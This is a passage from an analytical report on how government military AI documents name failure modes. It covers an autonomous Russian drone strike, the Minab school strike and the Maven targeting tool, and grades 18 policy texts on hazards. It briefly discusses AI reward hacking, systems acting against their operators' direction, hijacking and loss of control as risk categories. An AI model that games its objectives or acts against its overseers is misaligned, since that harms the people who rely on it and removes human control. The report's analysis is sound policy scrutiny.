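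The deaths and some of the hardware are well established. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the recovered computer was its Jetson Orin, a civilian module that costs a few hundred dollars. Investigators also found unencrypted object-recognition software, according to Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*.

The claim that AI chose the target comes from Ukrainian officials and from specialists who examined the wreckage. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports their account that operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station, and that on the last stretch it picked its own target with software trained to recognise propane tanks. Investigators found no remote-control antennas on the drones, but they did find stored images of the terrain and code listing the kinds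 of object to attack. These findings are stronger evidence than the computer module, since such modules have many uses. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that Ukraine's military believes it can prove the claim. The account is credible, though most of the evidence comes from one side in the war.

Even if every detail is right, the software's choice of target did not cause these deaths. The drone failed to steer round a building, hit a wall and exploded before it reached the fuel tanks. That was either brittleness or an ordinary navigation failure. The drone was also following its operators' direction, since they had sent it to the petrol station. Had it worked perfectly, it would have blown up fuel at a civilian site, and the harm would have been deliberate.

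The description "fully autonomous" is also questionable. Under the US directive, the propane tanks at one chosen petrol station might count as a specific target group, which would make the drone only semi-autonomous.

The Red Cross strongly opposes AI weapons with no human involved, while some experts argue that such weapons are safer, according to El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026). A single crash cannot settle which side is right, because a fair comparison would need the rate at which piloted drones miss and hit bystanders.

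According to ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026), a Ukrainian weapons manufacturer has made a similar claim about Ukraine's own unmanned aircraft, saying that they attacked soldiers by themselves in a trial near Bakhmut. The company gains from the publicity, so its word alone is weak evidence.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, an air strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that the research group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Airwars puts the death toll between 157 and 168.

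Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the military's first two damage assessments, finished within a week, indicated that American forces had hit the school. A UN fact-finding mission later found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime there, according to Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). President Trump, however, has said, "I don't think it was us," and the United States has not accepted responsibility.

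Out-of-date intelligence is the best-supported explanation for the Minab school strike, though much of the detail comes from unnamed officials. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and a Revolutionary Guard base inside one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Decoder reports that an American analyst identified the building as a school as early as 2019, but the note was in a tool not linked to the target database. Cohen's sources add that senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date, for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war.

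Nobody has established what part AI played. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, Maven identified top-priority targets in the campaign and helped choose weapons. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site itself. But in March officials told The New York Times (2026) that the cause was probably human error and unlikely to be new technology.

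These accounts are compatible. A letter published by the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026) describes "preselected lists" of targets for the opening strikes. If the school was already on such a list as part of a base, Maven could have quickly recommended it by ranking a record that people had created and failed to correct. Such a failure does not fit neatly under any of the six modes. It resembles brittleness because the world had changed, but the outdated information was in a database entry rather than in what a model had learned.

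Whether the officers showed automation bias depends on what they saw. Approving Maven's recommendation without looking at recent imagery would be a clear example. But the reported warnings were also built into the targeting software, and commanders who override a program's warnings are not trusting it too much. Officers could have done both, accepting the recommendation and dismissing the warnings in order to work faster.

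American forces had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a pace of roughly 460 a day, or one every three minutes. Staffing may also have mattered. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon office that was updating its lists of protected sites, a former official there told Associated Press, and those lists were already known to be out of date.

The inquiry could resolve much of this. An investigator outside Central Command, which ran the campaign, reportedly submitted a first report in April, but the Pentagon had not published it by late October. Until it does, Minab is strong evidence that fast targeting with old data can kill civilians, but only suggestive evidence about AI.

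Some targeting specialists instead want more automation. The Decoder describes their proposal for software that compares target records with public maps and refers any mismatch to a person. Such a check might have exposed the error in Minab if the map showed a school. But officers would still have had to act on the warning, and commanders had reportedly bypassed the warnings they already had.

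## What the documents name, what they omit, and why

Governments do not name hazards in proportion to the public evidence for them. Five of the 18 government texts in the table below name escalation, for which the evidence comes mostly from simulated crises. None describes goal misspecification, even though misspecified targeting criteria helped bring down a British Tornado jet in 2003.

N means named, D described, I implied and A absent. "Implied at most" counts as I. The table omits texts whose grades were only minimums, such as India's framework and the Australian workshop report. It also omits the condensed readout of China's position in 2026.

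| Text | Automation bias | Spoofing | Brittleness | Escalation | Control: hijacking | Control: no time to intervene | Control: system acts against direction | Goal misspecification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US strategy, 2018 | I | N | N | D | D | I | I | I |
| NATO strategy, 2021 | I | D | I | A | D | I | I | I |
| China's position paper, 2021 | I | I | I | N | I | I | I | A |
| UK strategy, 2022 | I | N | I | N | D | D | I | I |
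| UK policy statement, 2022 | I | I | D | A | I | D | I | I |
| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 | I | N | D | A | D | I | I | I |
| REAIM Call to Action, 2023 | D | A | I | N | A | D | I | I |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | N | A | I | A | I | I | I | I |
| Canada's strategy, 2024 | D | D | D | I | D | I | I | I |
| Japan's basic policy, 2024 | N | D | N | A | D | I | N | I |
| NATO revision, 2024 | I | I | I | A | I | I | I | I |
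| REAIM Blueprint, 2024 | I | A | I | N | I | I | I | I |
| UK JSP 936, 2024 | D | N | D | A | D | D | I | I |
| China's reply to the UN, 2025 | I | I | I | D | I | I | I | A |
| Japan's guideline, 2025 | N | N | N | A | I | I | I | I |
| Pentagon memo, January 2026 | A | A | I | A | I | A | I | I |
| REAIM Pathways, 2026 | I | N | I | N | D | I | N | I |
| White House memorandum, June 2026 | I | D | D | A | D | I | I | I |
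| **Named or described** | 6 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Governments name spoofing more often than any other failure mode. Six texts name it and four more describe it. Almost as many texts cover hijacking, but they only describe it, since the Pentagon dropped the phrase "loss of control" from its directive in 2023. Four texts describe a lack of time to intervene, but none name it. For a system that acts against direction, 16 of the 18 grades are "implied", and the two "named" grades both depend on the most likely reading of an ambiguous phrase.

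The grades for escalation are unusually split, with five texts naming it, ten leaving it out, and only three in between. Part of that split comes from the grading method. Testing and training are such common safeguards that nearly every text gets at least "implied" for brittleness or automation bias. No routine engineering safeguard corresponds to escalation, so a text that doesn't discuss it gets no credit.

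The UK's JSP 936 and Japan's basic policy are the most explicit, each naming or describing five of the eight hazards. In each case, a single defence ministry was writing for its own staff. NATO's 2024 revision and the Pentagon's January 2026 memo name or describe none. The UK strategy and JSP 936 together cover six, and the two they omit are a machine acting against direction and a wrongly set goal.

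By 2026 the emphasis had moved away from the people who use AI. Six of the 15 earlier texts name or describe automation bias and four describe the lack of time to intervene, but none of the three texts from 2026 does either. The REAIM series describes outside interference more clearly than before, and the White House restored some of what the January memo had left out. Three documents are a small sample, though, and two of them come from one administration. Changing a few grades by one step would also change these totals, so only the large differences between columns deserve much weight.

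### What a language model found in 950 documents

*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study that covers civilian as well as military policy. It classifies over 950 laws, standards and other texts from the AGORA archive against a list of 24 AI risks, using a language model to read the texts. The team came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University.

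CSET explains that the researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 after giving the same six documents to five language models and six human reviewers. The model then scored every document from 1 to 3 on each risk. A score of 1 means no mention, 2 means a few sentences without specific measures, and 3 means clear procedures for dealing with the risk, typically in at least a paragraph.

The most covered risks in this first round were failures of governance, attacks on AI systems and lack of transparency. The least covered were the welfare of AI systems, risks from several AI systems interacting, and the devaluation of human work. The MIT AI Risk Initiative later ranked risks by their coverage in about 1,000 documents. Attacks on AI systems came first, and lack of robustness joined the top group.

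*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives exact figures for 684 US federal documents dated from January 2020 to 20 January 2026. Four of its categories overlap with the failure modes.

| Category in the study | Closest failure modes | Documents that mention it | Of these, documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses and attacks | Spoofing, hijacking | 332 (49%) | 73 (22%) |
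| Lack of capability or robustness | Brittleness | 261 (38%) | 71 (27%) |
| Over-reliance and unsafe use | Automation bias | 82 (12%) | 24 (29%) |
| AI pursuing its own goals | Goal misspecification, system acts against direction | 38 (6%) | 10 (26%) |

The order is much the same as in the military table, with attackers at the top and an AI's own goals at the bottom. The last column, unlike the military grades, also shows how often drafters go into detail once they mention a subject. They do so about as often for over-reliance and an AI's own goals as for security, but they mention those two subjects much less often.

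The categories match military failure modes only loosely. Over-reliance includes emotional dependence on a chatbot as well as an officer's excessive trust in a targeting program. The category of AI pursuing its own goals includes reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not want, so it covers both misspecification and disobedience. Escalation between states has no category. The nearest, "competitive dynamics", which 251 documents mention, concerns races that lead developers or governments to release unsafe systems.

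The study also uses a stricter rule than the one used for the military grades. Its model was instructed to count a risk only if the document addressed the risk itself, so a general safeguard was not enough. Under that rule, the 16 "implied" grades for goal misspecification would probably all become zeros.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the model applied the rule too loosely and tended to mark documents as covering a risk when they only contained language about governance. Such errors matter most for rare risks. If the model wrongly marked only 3 per cent of the 684 federal documents as discussing an AI's own goals, about 20 of the 38 mentions would be false.

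A trial on six documents was unlikely to reveal this. If 6 per cent of documents discuss a risk, there is about a 70 per cent chance that none of six picked at random will discuss it. The researchers may have chosen their six to cover a wider range, but a systematic validation was still under way in the spring of 2026, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative.

The sample also has limits. Most documents in AGORA are in English and from the United States, and many are proposals that never became law. A narrow bill counts as much as a major executive order. The archive includes Directive 3000.09, but Hung and colleagues note that classified national security documents may be missing. The study is therefore good evidence that American drafters write far more about attacks than about objectives, but weak evidence about drafters in other countries.

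### Enemies, operators and objectives

Five explanations could account for the gaps in the military texts, and more than one may be true. The first is that governments see danger in enemies who attack a system and operators who mishandle it, but seldom in the objective its designers gave it. This is mostly an inference from the texts' wording, since officials rarely describe what they overlook. If it is right, spoofing, hijacking and automation bias should be prominent in the texts and goal misspecification rare.

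The evidence fits the part about enemies well. Spoofing and hijacking account for 19 of the 46 "named" or "described" grades in the table, while a disobedient machine and a wrongly set goal together account for two. NATO added AI-enabled disinformation to its concerns in 2024. China's 2021 paper describes a different danger from enemies, that of a rival with better AI.

The documents give less support to the idea that governments blame operators. Governments that did so would probably write a good deal about automation bias, but only six texts name or describe it. The Pentagon's directive does list "human error" first among the causes of failure, without specifying the error.

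Brittleness is harder to reconcile with this explanation, because it is a fault in the machine and eight texts name or describe it. Governments are evidently willing to admit that AI can fail by itself, but they leave out the narrower case of an AI system that succeeds at the wrong task.

At least one official body knew of that danger. In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon, issued its *AI Principles*. The supporting document tells testers to watch for "mis-specifying a goal or value-function". A value function is a system's estimate of how good each situation is. The document also mentions systems that become stuck in an unwanted optimum. For example, a supply program rewarded for deliveries per day might get stuck serving only the nearest bases, because every small change to its routes would lower its score.

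The board left misspecification out of the five principles it proposed, and the Pentagon's final version of 2020 doesn't contain it either. The omission therefore began with the board, before any government lawyer edited its text. The board had treated misspecification as one of many technical problems for testers, which suggests that it thought the problem didn't belong in a short list of values, rather than that it believed only enemies are dangerous.

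The MIT researchers suggest a simpler reason for such patterns, which is that drafters write most about risks that fit established regulatory ideas. Armies dealt with jamming and decoys long before they had AI and already had words and procedures for both, but they had no equally familiar category for a weapon that follows a bad instruction perfectly.

### What negotiation removes

If consensus drafting removes contested risks, texts that many governments negotiate should be vaguer than those that one ministry writes. RSIS analysts attribute the missing nuclear clause in the 2026 REAIM text to consensus drafting, and Depp gives the same explanation for the Political Declaration. A former NATO official has said that allies avoid topics on which they disagree.

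The totals give this some support. The six multinational texts name or describe an average of 1.8 of the eight hazards, compared with 2.9 for the 12 national texts. But the most explicit national texts are also internal rules or policies, so their purpose may matter as much as who wrote them.

Escalation shows the opposite pattern. It is probably the most political of the hazards, because it concerns what governments do to one another, yet half of the multinational texts name it, while only a third of the national texts name or describe it. Automation bias also fits the pattern poorly, since the Political Declaration names it and the Pentagon's own directive does not.

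The Pentagon's January 2026 memo is the clearest evidence that negotiation does not explain every omission. One official signed it without needing any ally's agreement, and it leaves out more than any multinational text in the table. Negotiation explains why particular clauses were lost, especially the nuclear one, but it cannot explain why governments neglect goal misspecification just as much when they write alone.

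### Whether speculative risks weaken a text

Some experts would leave certain hazards out on purpose. They worry that a declaration that mentions superintelligent machines will look like science fiction, and that officers will then ignore its advice on training and tests. GC REAIM came close to this view in its 2025 note to the United Nations. The commission warned that AI's complexity leads to "inflated expectations" and misguided uses, and wanted frameworks that separate current capabilities from "speculative future developments".

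Diplomats have shown some sympathy for this. The 2023 REAIM Call to Action lists "myth busting" among the ways to improve understanding of military AI. The 2024 Blueprint calls for a "realistic approach" to governance, though it also says that some risks are unforeseeable.

The concern is reasonable. Military officers can act on a warning about data poisoning now, but they can do little about superintelligence. Governments also have limited patience in negotiations, and arguing over a distant danger could use up the time they need for a nearer one.

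But a text can separate present from future risks and still address the future ones, by giving them their own paragraph and calling for research instead of immediate safeguards. The 2026 REAIM text does roughly this when it asks governments to anticipate advances that outpace methods of assurance. The summit's hosts also made artificial general intelligence, AI agents and human control the subject of the first plenary session, according to the programme (REAIM, 2026).

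The drop in endorsements in 2026 is weak evidence for the worry, since no government appears to have cited the mention of superintelligence as its reason for not endorsing.

The argument is also limited to machines that escape human control altogether. Goal misspecification has happened with ordinary software, and in 2019 the Defense Innovation Board treated it as a matter for routine testing. A drafter who omits goal misspecification because it sounds futuristic has confused it with its most extreme form.

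### Secrecy and internal rules

Defence ministries can answer that the detail exists but is classified, or belongs in rules for their own staff. The Defense Innovation Board, for example, tested its draft of the Pentagon's AI principles in a classified "red team" session, in which participants look for weaknesses, and in an exercise that drew on current intelligence about AI in warfare. Outsiders cannot know which failures came up. NATO's public summary of its 2024 strategy also has few details, as Breaking Defense remarked at the time.

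Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 also leaves much to later work. It instructs two senior officials to formulate "concrete, testable requirements" for carrying out the AI principles. An engineer who wanted to know how robust a target-recognition program must be would have to consult those requirements rather than the directive.

If this explanation is right, internal rules should name failure modes more explicitly than public strategies do. The published half of the UK's JSP 936 is more explicit about brittleness and over-reliance, but not about escalation or goal misspecification.

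Secrecy explains why the documents omit test results and thresholds much better than it explains why they omit failure modes. As with NATO's strategies, naming a failure mode in general terms reveals nothing about a particular weapon. Secrecy would also give a ministry more reason to omit spoofing than automation bias, because revealing how an enemy could deceive its weapons is riskier than admitting that its officers trust computers too much. But six texts in the table name spoofing, and only three name automation bias.

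### Inherited sentences

Drafters of official texts often start from an earlier text, and some say so. Steene and Jenks write that the Political Declaration's measure on bias is based on a Pentagon principle and is very similar to NATO's.

Besides the deactivation sentence, later documents borrowed a sentence about reliability from earlier ones. Small changes to its wording affected how well it guards against brittleness.

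| Text | How narrowly to define an AI system's job | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Innovation Board, 2019 | "explicit, well-defined domain of use" | "safety, security, and robustness" |
| US principles, 2020 | "explicit, well-defined uses" | "safety, security, and effectiveness" |
| NATO strategy, 2021 | "explicit, well-defined use cases" | Safety, security and robustness |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | "explicit, well-defined uses" | "safety, security, and effectiveness" |

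A "domain of use" can include the conditions in which a system works, while a "use" may be only its purpose, so moving a program from desert to forest changes its domain but not its use. The Pentagon's version, which refers to "uses", therefore gives testers less reason to repeat their tests after such a move. It also replaced "robustness", the usual word for the opposite of brittleness, with "effectiveness". NATO restored "robustness", but the Political Declaration went back to "effectiveness".

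If copying explains the omissions, documents that copy a source should leave out the hazards it leaves out, and this holds for escalation. The Pentagon removed "escalatory" from the deactivation sentence in 2020. The directive, NATO's 2021 strategy and the Political Declaration all use later forms of the sentence, and none of them names escalation. The three REAIM summit texts don't use the sentence, and all three name escalation. Diplomats at a summit on international security might have raised escalation anyway, so the copied sentence may not be the whole cause.

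Copying can also spread a warning from one document to another. Two of the three texts that name automation bias are Japanese, and both borrowed the warning. Both would probably omit it if Japanese officials had written every line themselves.

Copying does not explain why the documents omit goal misspecification. China's position paper has different origins from the American principles, and REAIM's diplomats wrote a new text for each summit, yet none of these documents describes the hazard. Copying also explains only why an omission persists, not why the first drafter made it.

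### Testing and the catch-all phrase

The remaining explanation is that drafters think provisions on "unintended behaviour" and thorough testing already cover the failure modes they don't list. Steene and Jenks come closest to defending this. They write that the measure on unintended behaviour applies to every kind of military AI, at any stage of its life, and that testing should be more rigorous where the consequences of failure are more serious.

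Directive 3000.09 applies the same idea more practically. Before the Department of Defense fields an autonomous weapon, reviewers must verify that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct "any unintended system behaviors" discovered later. The reviewers don't need to predict those behaviors.

This explanation fits the goal misspecification column better than the other four do. All 16 of the column's "implied" grades depend on broad phrases or general safeguards, such as validation and intended functions. The explanation fits spoofing badly. Testing against a clever enemy is also a general safeguard, yet the directive lists jamming, spoofing and decoys separately. The directive seems to rely on general safeguards alone for some hazards but not for others.

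JSP 936 suggests that a document with strict testing rules still needs a list of failure modes. Its testing rules are among the most demanding of any text in the table, and it is also one of the two most explicit about what can go wrong. It had to describe the hazards because testers need to know what to test for.

The catch-all is defensible because a broad phrase covers failures that nobody has yet imagined. A list goes out of date, as the directive's twelve causes from 2012 have, and a contractor may decide that a hazard missing from the list is not its responsibility.

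It is more doubtful that testing can do what the principles rely on it to do. Four months before the Pentagon adopted them, its advisers on the Defense Innovation Board called traditional testing methods insufficient for some systems that keep learning. The board also noted that a program that makes predictions may have no known right answers to compare its output with, and that testing many connected AI systems together "may in fact be impossible".

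A document can also combine a list with a catch-all. The 2023 directive does this by introducing its twelve causes of failure with the words "including, but not limited to". Adding a badly chosen objective as a thirteenth cause would have taken one line.
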